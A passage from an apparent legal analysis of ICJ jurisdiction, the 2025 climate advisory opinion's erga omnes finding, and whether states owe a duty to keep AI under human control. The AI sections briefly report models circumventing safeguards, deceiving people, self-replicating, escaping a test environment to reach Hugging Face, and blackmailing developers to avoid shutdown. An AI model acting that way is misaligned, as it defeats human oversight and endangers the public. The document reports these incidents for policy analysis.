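The Democratic Republic of the Congo had a far more direct interest than any of these applicants when it sued Rwanda in 2002, accusing Rwandan troops of massacres and other grave abuses on Congolese territory. Rwanda was a party to the Genocide Convention but had made a reservation to Article IX, and it had no declaration under the optional clause.

The Congo argued that Rwanda's reservation was invalid because the ban on genocide is peremptory and owed to all states. In 2006 the Court rejected this argument and found by fifteen votes to two that it had no jurisdiction under any of the treaties the Congo had cited. The reservation concerned only who could judge Rwanda's conduct, so Rwanda remained bound not to commit genocide. In *East Timor*, the Court had already separated duties owed to all states from consent to jurisdiction. It now applied the same rule to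 peremptory norms, even though the Congo said it was the direct victim. Five judges who agreed with the outcome wrote separately, calling it a matter for serious concern that states could still choose whether to let the Court hear genocide claims against them.

A court's jurisdiction depends on consent between the two states in a case, which explains much of the practical value of letting uninjured states sue. Bangladesh could not sue Myanmar under Article IX, but The Gambia could because neither it nor Myanmar had excluded that clause. Letting more states sue makes it more likely that one of them has a jurisdictional link with the wrongdoer, but it does not help if the wrongdoer has accepted no court's jurisdiction, as in Rwanda's case.

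### Judging a state that is not in court

The Court also declines to decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal position of a state that has not consented. This is the *Monetary Gold* rule, from a 1954 case about gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. The gold belonged to Albania's national bank. Britain wanted it as compensation that Albania owed for the mines in the *Corfu Channel* case, while Italy claimed it because Albania had nationalised the bank, in which Italy had a large stake. Italy sued Britain, France and the United States, which controlled the gold. The Court could not decide Italy's claim without ruling on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to the case.

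Portugal's claim in *East Timor* failed under the same rule. Portugal argued that UN resolutions had already established its authority over the territory, so the Court could judge Australia's conduct without judging Indonesia's. The majority did not think the resolutions settled that much, so the Court would still have had to decide whether Indonesia had the right to make the treaty with Australia. Christopher Weeramantry, one of two dissenters, thought the Court could have judged Australia's acts by Australia's own duty to respect the Timorese people's right to self-determination.

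The rule does not bar a case just because the ruling might affect a state that is not a party. In 1992 the Court allowed Nauru to sue Australia over phosphate mining on the island before independence, although a ruling might also have affected Britain and New Zealand, which had shared responsibility for administering it. The judges did not have to decide first whether either of those two states had broken the law.

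For AI, the rule would matter most in claims about assistance. If one state supplied chips to another whose government let a developer run dangerous systems without supervision, a court could not easily hold the supplying state responsible for helping with a breach without first finding that the other government had committed one. A claim against a government for failing to supervise a laboratory on its own territory would not have this problem, even if the laboratory had foreign owners.

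### A dispute before the case

The Court settles disputes, so the two states must already disagree when one files a case. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. It argued that they owed this duty to every state. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those cases went forward. The Marshall Islands could rely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty against Britain, but India and Pakistan had never joined it, so the claims against them rested on customary international law.

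In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases. It held that a dispute exists only if the respondent was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its views. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority found this statement too general because it did not identify what any particular government had done wrong, and Britain had not attended. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases and eight to eight in the British case, which the president's casting vote decided. James Crawford, by then a judge, dissented. He thought that a state could become party to a dispute through a disagreement among many states, as Ethiopia and Liberia had with South Africa.

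The judges were more flexible with The Gambia. Its speeches at the UN had not mentioned the Genocide Convention, but they came shortly after UN investigators accused Myanmar of crimes resembling genocide. A month before suing, The Gambia also sent Myanmar a formal note accusing it of breaching the convention. Myanmar did not answer, and the Court inferred that it rejected the accusation. The judges explained that a state could otherwise prevent a dispute from arising by saying nothing.

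A government that wanted to sue over the supervision of AI should therefore do more than express alarm at a summit. It should write to the host state, identify the duty and the failure, and allow some time for a reply. This is easy, but it warns the host state, and a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction under the optional clause can usually change its declaration before the case is filed. Britain changed its declaration in February 2017, four months after it had won. It now requires six months' written notice of most claims and excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

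## The International Court's climate opinion of 2025

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ advised the UN General Assembly that every state owes its duties to protect the climate to all other states. The Court had never called an environmental duty *erga omnes* (owed to all) before. For the duties in the climate treaties, it relied on the words "common concern of humankind", which governments had put in the preambles without saying what followed from them. The judges spent five paragraphs on this question, and lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. The opinion also covers what a careful government must do and when it breaks the law, which matters just as much to a state that wants to object before harm occurs.

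### Vanuatu's request

Law students at the University of the South Pacific had the idea of asking the Court for an opinion and persuaded the government of Vanuatu to take it up. Courtoy's *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague* reports that Vanuatu gathered a core group of 18 states and that 132 of the UN's 193 members co-sponsored the resolution. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023.

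The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the text of the resolution. The General Assembly asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate system from human emissions of greenhouse gases. It also asked what legal consequences states face if they have significantly harmed that system, both with respect to vulnerable countries, such as small island states, and with respect to people of present and future generations. Governments and international organisations made more than 250 submissions, a record for the Court.

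The judges kept their answer general. They declined to consider whether any particular state had broken the law, and held that specially affected or vulnerable states have in principle the same remedies as any other injured state. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf objected that his colleagues had in effect rewritten a question about harm to the most vulnerable countries. Papadaki's *In a general manner* argues that the generality has made the opinion easier to build on. The International Law Commission, for example, has already used it in new studies of due diligence and reparation.

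### The duty to prevent significant harm

The customary duty began with a dispute over air pollution. Fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged property in the United States, and in 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind. The ICJ stated the modern rule in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. A state must "use all the means at its disposal" to stop activities in its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment.

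Some governments argued that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm and so excludes climate change, which is global and cumulative. The International Law Commission had called this question "somewhat unsettled" in 2021. The Court settled it by citing its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, by Jahn and Suchantke, accurately describes this as deduction from a broad principle of prevention, but the judges also noted that most participants thought the duty applied to climate change.

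The duty applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Judges assess the risk by combining the probability of the harm with its severity, and the greater these are, the more a state has to do. A government would therefore still have the duty if the harm were unlikely but grave enough. The duty also applies when many actors together cause the harm and each state's share is hard to work out.

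Much of this came from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court set up under the 1982 convention. In 2011 its seabed chamber gave an opinion on states that sponsor companies operating on the deep seabed. It held that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's ordinary duty of care and mentioned the *erga omnes* character of duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and deep seabed.

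The Tribunal gave a further opinion on 21 May 2024. CISDL's *2024 ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* reports that a commission of small island states requested it. The Tribunal treated greenhouse gases as marine pollution, so parties to the convention must control emissions from land-based sources such as power stations. It called the standard of care stringent.

The ICJ adopted the Tribunal's 2024 method of assessing risk and its stringent standard. The Tribunal was interpreting a treaty about the sea, but the ICJ applied the same approach to the whole climate system and to customary law, which also binds states that have joined none of the treaties.

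### What due diligence requires

A state does not break the duty just because harm occurs. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the ICJ had explained that a duty to prevent obliges a state to use all means reasonably available to it, and does not oblige it to succeed. The Court now set out seven elements for judging whether a state has been diligent about the climate:

- The state must have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that regulate the activity, and must be vigilant in making them work. The rules must cover private as well as public operators.
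- It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess the harm. The standard becomes stricter as knowledge improves, and a state should use technology that is readily available to reduce the risk.
- International standards help to determine what is adequate, including some non-binding ones, such as recommended technical norms.
- States with more money and expertise must do more. A poorer state may have an excuse for doing less, but limited means do not justify undue delay.
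- Lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to put off preventive action.
- The state must assess risks in advance, with a specific environmental impact assessment for particularly significant projects.
- It must sometimes notify and consult other states, when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is necessary to decide how to prevent it.

The element on scientific certainty is the precautionary principle, which governments had endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration for threats of serious or irreversible damage. The ICJ agreed with the 2011 seabed opinion that a state is not diligent if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", which is a much lower threshold than proof. The judges qualified this by writing that precaution guides states "where applicable", and they did not specify what measures a merely plausible risk requires.

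The Court called the standard of care required on climate change stringent because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had established the danger beyond dispute, and because the risk is urgent and affects every state. A government that ignored a risk on which scientists disagree could still be in breach, but it could argue that the law demands less of it than the opinion demands on emissions. The government's own view would not settle the matter, because the Court held that the existence of the risk and the required level of care are both objective questions.

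### How a state breaks the duty

Several governments argued that they could not be responsible for emissions from private companies. The Court answered in paragraph 428 that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to take the legal measures necessary to limit its companies' emissions. A state may therefore be responsible without proof that the companies acted on its behalf. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". A government can also break its obligations through activities it permits or supports, such as by licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fuel.

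In paragraph 433 the judges added that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". The International Law Commission had taken this position in 2001, but the Court's environmental judgments left it in doubt. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, points to the pulp mills case and a later dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. In both, the Court seemed to suggest that a state that skipped preventive steps, such as an impact assessment, had not broken the main duty unless damage followed. Brunnée thinks the 2025 opinion removes that suggestion, so a state may be in breach as soon as its measures fall short of what the risk requires.

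In paragraph 429, however, the judges described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations, which fits poorly with this reading. A respondent could cite that description to argue that harm is still part of the breach. Brunnée's view is probably the better one, because paragraph 433 deals directly with the point, and a duty to prevent harm would be of little use if nobody could invoke it until the harm had occurred.

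To obtain compensation, an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and its loss. Scientists can often link a heatwave or flood to climate change in general, but the claimant must also show how far a particular state's breach contributed to the damage. The claimant does not have to sue every responsible state at once. A state that asks only for the breach to stop does not have to prove that the breach caused damage.

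### From common interest to a duty towards all

Paragraphs 439 to 443 deal with who may complain. The Court first asked whether the character of the climate duties had special legal consequences. Several participants had argued that the Court had already recognised some of the relevant duties, especially those concerning human rights, as *erga omnes*, but the Court did not rely on human rights for its answer.

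In paragraph 440, on customary law, the judges observed that certain rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system" may produce obligations *erga omnes* (owed to all). They said that all states have a common interest in protecting shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. They concluded that states' duties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases, "in particular the obligation to prevent significant transboundary harm", are obligations *erga omnes*.

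*Open the Floodgates* (Urs, 2025) shows that the Court's authority for this conclusion consists of a few short passages. In 2022 the International Law Commission cited the 2011 seabed opinion when it wrote that rules on common spaces, "in particular common heritage regimes", may produce obligations *erga omnes*. In 2025 the Court cited the Commission. The subject became broader each time, from the high seas and the deep seabed to common spaces in general, and then to global common goods. The citation supports the Court's conclusion only indirectly, because the climate is not a place and states had chosen to call it a common concern instead of a common heritage. Urs adds that the citation is misleading, because the Commission had been divided on this question in its work on the atmosphere.

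When the judges turned to the treaties, also in paragraph 440, they did use the label. They recalled that the parties to the 1992 climate convention and the Paris Agreement had acknowledged climate change as a common concern of humankind that required a global response. They inferred that the treaties protect an essential interest of all states, and that the duties in them are therefore *erga omnes partes*. The judges thus used the preambles as evidence of the treaties' purpose, while the duties themselves came from the articles.

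Jahn and Suchantke treat common interest and common concern as a joint basis for both conclusions. That reflects the general outlook of the judges, who used the phrase "common concern" freely elsewhere. They applied it to the ozone layer, although the ozone treaties do not contain it. They also wrote, in consecutive sentences, that climate change is a common concern and that cooperation is a legal obligation and not a choice, leaving the reader to connect the two. In paragraph 440, however, "common concern" supports only the conclusion about treaties, while the customary duty rests on the common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas.

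Paragraphs 441 and 442 set out which states may invoke another state's responsibility. Any party to the climate treaties may do so when another party fails to meet the "main mitigation obligations", which concern cutting emissions and preserving forests and other things that absorb them. Any state may do so for breaches of the customary duties, under Article 48 of the articles on state responsibility. Other states can therefore still bring complaints under customary law against a country that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States has done.

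In paragraph 443 the Court said that uninjured states can make the claims listed in Article 48. They can demand an end to the breach, guarantees of non-repetition, and reparation for others but not for themselves. The Court explained elsewhere that, to end a breach, a state may have to revoke the laws or administrative decisions that caused it.

*Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2026) describes the point about reparation as new for the Court. In 2001 the Commission had presented this claim as partly a development of the law, and the judges adopted it without citing any later practice. Nobody has settled how money for climate damage would reach the victims. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that the UN secretariat or the international fund for climate loss and damage might handle it.

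The opinion does not give any court jurisdiction. As Papadaki notes, a state that wants to sue still needs the other state's consent.

### Criticism of the reasoning

Urs mainly objects that a common interest now seems enough to make a duty *erga omnes*. In earlier cases the judges had also mentioned the importance of the rights involved, or the fact that often nobody could complain if only injured states were allowed to. Neither reason appears in these paragraphs, although the description of the climate as an "essential interest" comes close to the first. Jackson and Paddeu recall that James Crawford once asked which international obligations do not in some sense protect a collective interest. If there are hardly any, the test excludes very little.

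Jackson and Paddeu also find a gap in paragraph 440. The Court wrote that only "certain" rules on common goods produce duties of this kind, but its reason, a common interest in protecting those goods, applies to all such rules. They suggest filling the gap with a structural argument like Arangio-Ruiz's, since a breach of duties to protect the climate may affect no country in particular. Adding this argument makes the conclusion more convincing, but the judges did not make the argument themselves.

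It is unclear which obligations the Court's treaty conclusion covers. Paragraph 440 refers to "the obligations of States under these treaties", but the next paragraph refers only to the main mitigation obligations. The Paris Agreement also requires rich countries to provide money to poorer ones. If the conclusion covers that duty, any party could complain when a rich country fails to pay; if not, perhaps only the countries that should have received the money could.

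Urs and Judge Yusuf both criticise how little the Court did with the idea of an injured state. Yusuf wanted it to examine whether small island states count as injured under Article 42. Urs thinks some breaches of duties to protect the atmosphere might injure every state. If so, every state would have the fuller set of remedies and would not need Article 48.

Twelve separate opinions and declarations accompany the text, but according to Jackson and Paddeu only Yusuf and Dire Tladi mentioned obligations *erga omnes*. Tladi focused on how they relate to peremptory norms. Xue Hanqin, who had dissented on standing in 2012 and 2022, wrote separately without returning to the subject. This suggests that opposition on the bench has weakened, though agreement is easier in an advisory opinion because no government is being sued. The judges' unanimous vote also covered only the operative clause at the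 end. The findings on obligations *erga omnes* and claims by uninjured states appear only in the reasoning.

Judge Georg Nolte worried that the opinion might raise false hopes about climate litigation. Urs expects governments to become more reluctant to accept the Court's jurisdiction over environmental disputes, as Japan did after it lost the whaling case. If she is right, a broader right to complain could leave states with fewer chances to use it in court.

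### What is general and what is environmental

Several parts of the Court's reasoning rely on authorities that are not specific to the environment, which suggests that those parts could apply to other dangers. Its account of private actors drew partly on the 1980 case about the United States embassy in Tehran, where Iran had failed to protect diplomats from a crowd. The rule that prevention is a duty of conduct came from a genocide case. The rules on responsibility without damage and on claims by uninjured states belong to the general law of state responsibility, which covers every subject.

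Due diligence is harder to classify. Its requirements of regulation, enforcement, attention to science and consultation could apply to any hazardous industry, and the Commission is now studying due diligence as a general subject. But the Court took its precautionary approach from environmental law, and the requirement of an impact assessment from cases about shared rivers and borders. It also described the customary duty to cooperate as one "for the protection of the environment", although it traced the idea to the UN Charter, which also covers economic, social and humanitarian problems.

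The finding that the duty is *erga omnes* is the most closely tied to the environment. It depends on a common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas, and its wording covers only greenhouse gas emissions. Brunnée concludes from the wording that all the harm-prevention obligations are owed to all states, including the duties to assess risks and consult. That is reasonable for the climate, but harder to justify for a factory that poisons a river shared with one neighbouring state, since only that neighbour has an obvious interest in the river. Extending the finding to a danger outside the environment, such as loss of control of AI, would require some other reason why all states share a legal interest in preventing it.

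### The General Assembly's response in 2026

Vanuatu brought the opinion back to the General Assembly with a draft resolution, after four months and eleven rounds of consultations. According to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic record of the debate, Vanuatu's representative said that the Court had clarified existing law and not invented any. The draft did not assign responsibility to any state, and it reaffirmed the climate treaties as the main forum for negotiations.

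The Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. In the resolution, the Assembly welcomes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and calls on all states to comply with their climate obligations. It also asks the Secretary-General to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, and puts the subject on its agenda for 2028.

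The United States objected that the resolution treated non-binding conclusions, on which governments disagreed, as binding obligations. It considered the Court's approach an intrusion on each state's sovereign right to manage its energy policy. Saudi Arabia argued that the text appeared to create duties beyond those states had accepted in the climate treaties. It also argued that an advisory opinion provides no legal basis for a process to follow up on its implementation, and it disliked the wording on energy sources.

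While some states thought the resolution went too far, Algeria, speaking for a group of mostly Arab, African and Asian states, complained that it stressed emission cuts and neglected rich countries' duty to provide finance. Algeria's amendment would have added language from the Paris Agreement on that duty. The Assembly rejected two amendments before it voted on the resolution as a whole.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but they can be evidence of what states accept as law. The Court relied on a 1970 resolution when it found that the duty to cooperate was customary. The 2026 vote provides some of the state support that was missing from paragraph 440. Spain co-sponsored the resolution, although Sean Murphy had listed it in 2015 as one of four governments that denied any duty to all states to protect the atmosphere. Still, a vote to welcome a long opinion is weak evidence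 of agreement with each of its findings. Saudi Arabia opposed the resolution, but its explanation of its vote did not mention obligations owed to all states, so its opposition is also weak evidence of whether governments accept that finding.

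## What governments have said about losing control of AI, 2023 to 2026

Without a treaty, a duty to keep AI under human control would have to come from custom, and so from what governments say and do. Since 2023, governments have signed a series of declarations on advanced AI and have become more explicit that the danger is shared. But they have accepted few obligations, nearly all of them political rather than legal, and none of the main texts describes a duty owed to all other states.

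### Bletchley and Beijing, 2023

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in Bletchley Park. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and listed unintended problems of control among the sources of risk. They also called many AI risks "inherently international in nature".

The Bletchley Declaration is unusually good evidence because both the United States and China signed it. Any duty on states that host frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, would fall mainly on these two countries. They have nearly all of those developers, as the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar points out in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a UN News report.

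The governments used wording close to that of common concern when they promised to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", but they did not declare loss of control to be one of those risks. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems, mostly companies. The governments agreed to study the risks together and to build national policies that could differ according to each country's circumstances and laws. A government that did neither would have broken a political commitment, but not international law.

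In a statement from a follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, ministers described loss of control more concretely. They wrote that models might evade human oversight by circumventing safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without permission. China did not sign the statement.

Two weeks before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping had announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing. China called the governance of AI a common task for all countries that bears on the future of humanity, and wanted AI always to remain under human control. It also insisted on respect for national sovereignty and on every country's equal right to develop AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries. The idea of a common task is about as close to common concern as the Bletchley wording is. But a state could also cite the passages on sovereignty to refuse foreign inspections of its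 laboratories.

### The General Assembly and the Council of Europe, 2024

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, without a vote. The resolution covers only non-military AI and deals mostly with development and access. One stronger paragraph "calls upon" states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A system outside human control could well meet that description. But the paragraph is about using AI systems, so it does not clearly apply to a company that is still training one. "Calls upon" is also the Assembly's usual language for a recommendation.

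In July the Assembly adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. In September it adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. In the Compact, member states agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but they did not mention loss of control. Russia had tried to add a line against UN intervention in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction to the wider Pact for the Future, which contains the Compact as an annex. The Assembly declined to consider the proposal by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Since the UN Charter already contains such a limit, the vote is weak evidence about whether AI laboratories are a domestic matter.

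The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, produced the only binding text of the period. Its framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention binds signatories only once they have ratified it and it has entered into force. Parties must assess and reduce the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

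The convention's exceptions matter more for loss of control. The convention does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that lost control of a model during training might therefore fall outside the convention, although one could argue that the clause on testing covers testing this dangerous. A party that objected to another's conduct could negotiate or raise the matter at the conference of the parties, but the convention does not give any court jurisdiction over the dispute.

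### Warnings from UN experts and officials

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, published a preliminary report in June 2026. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes the panel as warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or through human misuse. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, told UN News that scientists could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause such harm as its capabilities increased.

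In July OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). In September the panel responded by warning that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (2026) by Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI.

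The panel's members are experts who do not speak for governments, so their findings are neither state practice nor *opinio juris*. The findings may still have legal effects, because under the ICJ's climate opinion the standard of care depends on the state of knowledge. If states already have a duty to prevent significant harm from AI, a host government can no longer easily argue that it had no warning.

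The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and is due to meet again in May 2027. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that countries should align on how to "test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility", which suggests he did not think they had done so yet. Much of the discussion was about access. Tammsaar said developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up.

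On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, went further, telling the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Türk, *HRC63*, speech transcript, 2026). He wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification. A week later he wrote to governments and developers, asking for action on frontier models "grounded in international human rights law" (quoted in The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

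Türk addressed the right states, since the hosts and their chip suppliers could do most to prevent a loss of control. His reference to human rights law is useful because governments already have treaty duties to protect people's lives, including against private companies. But he asked states to agree on limits, which implies that those limits did not yet exist. The Next Web notes that the Human Rights Council cannot bind states, and that the EU's AI Act, which does contain binding prohibitions, concerns how people use AI rather than what a system can do. Governments were meanwhile bringing competing AI proposals to the Council, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

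A campaign launched at the UN in September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They had not done so when Türk spoke, four months before the deadline.

### The September call

Norway and Finland led the first statement in which a sizeable group of governments made human control its main subject. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission. The countries are:

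- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye.
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

The list of signatories remained open, and press reports soon put the total at 21 or 22. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 22 September, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

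The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". "Must" is stronger than the "should" of most political texts, but the leaders did not say who has to ensure this. They also wrote that AI must be developed in line with international law, without identifying a rule. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

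The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They did not name a company or a host state, or suggest that any government had broken the law by failing to prevent these incidents. This was an obvious occasion to mention a legal duty covering such events, if they believed one already existed.

Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Security Council is potentially the most powerful body to have discussed the subject, because it can impose binding duties on every UN member when it finds a threat to the peace. But a briefing by company executives creates no legal duties, and the United States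 and China can each veto a resolution.

### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and AI companies together in Paris on 9 November. In the English text from his office, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories begin by reaffirming their "shared interest and common responsibility". This is the closest any of the 2026 texts comes to the language of common concern, but it expresses an interest in building advanced AI that is safe, useful and available to everyone, rather than concern about a danger. The French version, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026), uses *intérêt partagé*, whereas the French text of the 1992 climate convention uses *préoccupation*, or concern.

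The signatories call the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and write that no state, company or organisation can manage all of them alone. They include loss of control among the risks that a common evaluation framework should address.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Britain, France and Japan were not on the September list. The United States, China and India were not on either list.

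The declaration contains real commitments, but their legal significance depends partly on who made them. Developers made the promise most relevant to loss of control, which was to implement mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Companies' conduct does not create customary international law. Policy makers promised secure channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but the competent national authorities establish or recognise those standards, so a host state that set none would have nothing to comply with. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting serious incidents.

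In one passage, policy makers "recognize the need to ensure that legal frameworks clarify responsibilities" in cases of large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This supports the argument that states regard such damage as a legal matter, but it also suggests that they find the existing law unclear. The stated purpose is to give AI companies legal certainty.

A text labelled political can still be legally binding. In 1994 the ICJ held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a treaty, because they recorded specific commitments that the two governments had accepted. In *Nuclear Tests* it found that France had bound itself through public statements alone. The Paris declaration is unlikely to be binding on either basis, because its commitments are mostly too general and several are made jointly with companies, which cannot be parties to a treaty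 between states.

The governments also published different versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has an earlier list of six states and gives the agreed priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch texts add verification. Treaty negotiators would have settled on a single text before anyone signed, particularly on a point as contested as verification. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

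### The United States and China

The American position changed with the presidency. Under Joe Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe convention and proposed the UN General Assembly's resolution of March 2024. In February 2025, under Donald Trump, it refused to sign the final statement of the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Britain also declined to sign, citing its national interest.

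The United States objected to global governance of AI at the UN in September 2025, during a week of meetings that *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes as an effort to consider possible curbs on the technology. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to Aguirre, Trump himself rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the week of the September call. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

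These American statements are about who should govern AI. A government can refuse an international regulator and still accept that it must not let activities on its territory seriously harm other countries. Kratsios did not deny that older duty, so the statements are not clear objections to a duty of prevention. But they make it very hard to argue that the United States accepts a new duty, and its vote against the 2026 climate resolution suggests that it would resist extending the ICJ's reasoning to AI.

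China has been more consistent. VOV World reports that China and India both signed the February 2025 statement. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and the Chinese government's action plan treated AI as a potential "international public good". That phrase concerns sharing benefits, so it is closer to common heritage than to common concern. Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that China was among more than 20 countries that had nominated centres for a UN-backed network to spread AI skills.

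China therefore accepts that governing AI concerns everyone and that people should stay in control. It has not said that it owes other states a duty to supervise its own developers. In the earlier debate on the atmosphere, Sean Murphy counted China among the governments that denied there was a duty owed to all states. China would probably be no more willing to accept such a duty for an industry it considers strategic.

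The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This shows that the two main host states can make a specific statement about human control when both see an interest in it, but the statement covers military use of AI, not whether a company can contain its own model.

### The wording compared with 1988

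The 1988 climate resolution was not binding either, so it is a fair standard for judging how far governments have gone on AI.

| Text | Who supported it | How they described the problem | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly on climate, 1988 | All UN members, without a vote | "Common concern of mankind" | Nothing specific; action "should be taken" |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Risks "inherently international in nature" | To identify risks "of shared concern" and cooperate |
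| General Assembly on AI, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Risks from improper or malicious design and use | Nothing specific; states should stop uses that pose undue risks to human rights |
| September call, 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Nothing specific; requests to companies, governments and UN members |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | Risks "inherently global"; a "common responsibility" to build safe AI | Common evaluation, information sharing, whistleblower channels |

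The texts with the most support contain the least about loss of control. The Paris declaration goes into the most detail, but only nine states support it. In 1988 the governments of the largest emitters joined other governments in naming climate change as a problem. The nearest equivalent for AI is still the Bletchley Declaration, which is three years old and would probably not be signed by the current American government.

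No state or UN body appears to have called loss of control of AI a "common concern of humankind", or described a duty to prevent it as *erga omnes*. Governments make so many statements at the UN that one of them may have used either phrase in passing. But neither phrase is in the September call or the Paris declaration, where one would most expect it. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence organised its 2024 proposals under headings such as "common understanding", "common ground" and "common benefits", but its members served in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives.

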